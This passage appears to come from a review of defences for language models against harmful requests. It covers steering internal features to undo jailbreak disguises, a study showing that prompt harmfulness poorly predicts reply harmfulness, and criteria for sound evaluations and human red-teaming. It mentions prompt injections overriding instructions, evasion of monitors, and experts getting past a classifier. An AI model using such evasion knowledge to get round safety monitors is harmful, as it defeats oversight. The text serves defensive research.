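2. Compare the dictionary features that are active on those words in the two versions.
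3. Select features that the disguise changes consistently.
4. While the model replies to a new request, shift those features back towards their values without the disguise.

This method looks for how disguises change the way a model processes a request, so it does not need to identify a feature for harm. This avoids some of the difficulty of finding a complete and stable set of harm features. The training disguises had to contain the original request word for word, but the selected features also helped against attacks that rewrote it.

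In all four models, this method balanced safety and usefulness better than adding an ordinary mean-difference vector. General knowledge hardly changed, but the models followed instructions less well as safety increased. In three models, another training method, latent adversarial training, reached a higher maximum safety.

Once researchers have chosen the features and the strength of the shift, the intervention is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. The dictionary helps them choose a more selective vector, but the model can answer users without it.

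### Harmful requests and harmful replies

A detector can identify harmful requests accurately and still prevent little harm. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and gives harmful replies to the other 100. A detector that catches 797 of the 1,000 requests could prevent all 100 harmful replies, or none if the model would have refused all 797 anyway.

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the harmfulness of prompts with the harmfulness of the replies (a different team from the Mishra and colleagues who retested Latent Guard on reworded requests). They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and labelled 41,944 replies. Existing collections had marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies were harmful. The prompt's label matched the reply's label in 50.46%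 of cases.

That low agreement exaggerates the problem for filters that look for harmful requests. Of the 3,178 prompts marked malicious, only 520 came from AdvBench. The rest were prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions and don't necessarily ask for anything dangerous. A safe reply to one of them isn't evidence that a harm detector would have been wrong.

Of the 509 prompts that at least one model answered harmfully, all seven models answered only 18 harmfully. A classifier that sees only the prompt can't predict which models will answer it safely. If it blocks a prompt because some models answer it harmfully, users of the other models may lose a safe reply.

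Classifiers did better when they read the reply as well as the prompt. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts together with replies, and measured precision averaged across thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.04. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the reply added. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, improved from 0.05 to 0.89. The researchers did not train any classifier on prompts alone, so the comparison may make prompts look less informative than they are.

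After the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their scores on the whole reply. A service could stop many harmful replies at that point, but if it displays words as the model writes them, the user will already have seen the first part.

Reading the reply doesn't reveal whether the sender has permission, since the tree surgeon and the vandal would receive the same instructions. Hidden states don't help either, because the model computes them from the same text. If the correct decision depends on authorisation, a service needs reliable information from elsewhere, such as a verified professional account. People can also evade monitors, including those that read hidden states.

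### What a sound evaluation must include

Given these failures, a test should include at least four groups of requests: harmful requests in plain wording, the same requests reworded, harmless requests on the same subjects, and harmless requests reworded in the same ways. The researchers should check that rewording hasn't changed what each request asks for, and keep all versions of a request out of the training data.

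Evaluators should set the threshold before the test, using harmless requests like those the service receives. They can then report detection and false alarms separately for each group, and use the expected share of harmful requests to estimate how many alarms will be correct. The test should also cover the languages, conversation lengths and subjects that the service handles, because a defence can do well on average and still fail completely in one of them.

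To show that hidden states add something, researchers have to compare detectors that use them with text-only detectors trained on the same examples, including one that accounts for synonyms and a language model that reads the whole text. They should also compare them with the protected model's own refusals. To measure the practical benefit, researchers have to let the model reply with the defence switched off and count how many harmful replies and how many safe ones the defence would have blocked.

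Anyone testing a defence that changes the model should also measure the model's capability and how often it refuses legitimate requests about dangerous subjects. Whatever the defence, they should repeat the tests after each update to the model.

Finally, a fixed collection of prompts can't measure resistance to people who keep trying. Skilled testers should be able to see whether an attempt succeeded and revise it, and the results should state how much time and how many attempts they had. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in an incentive programme for testers found a method that got fully detailed answers to every target question from an intermediate version of Anthropic's system. They add that experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company has since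 built an automated testing system and compared it with human testers on its biological weapons classifiers.
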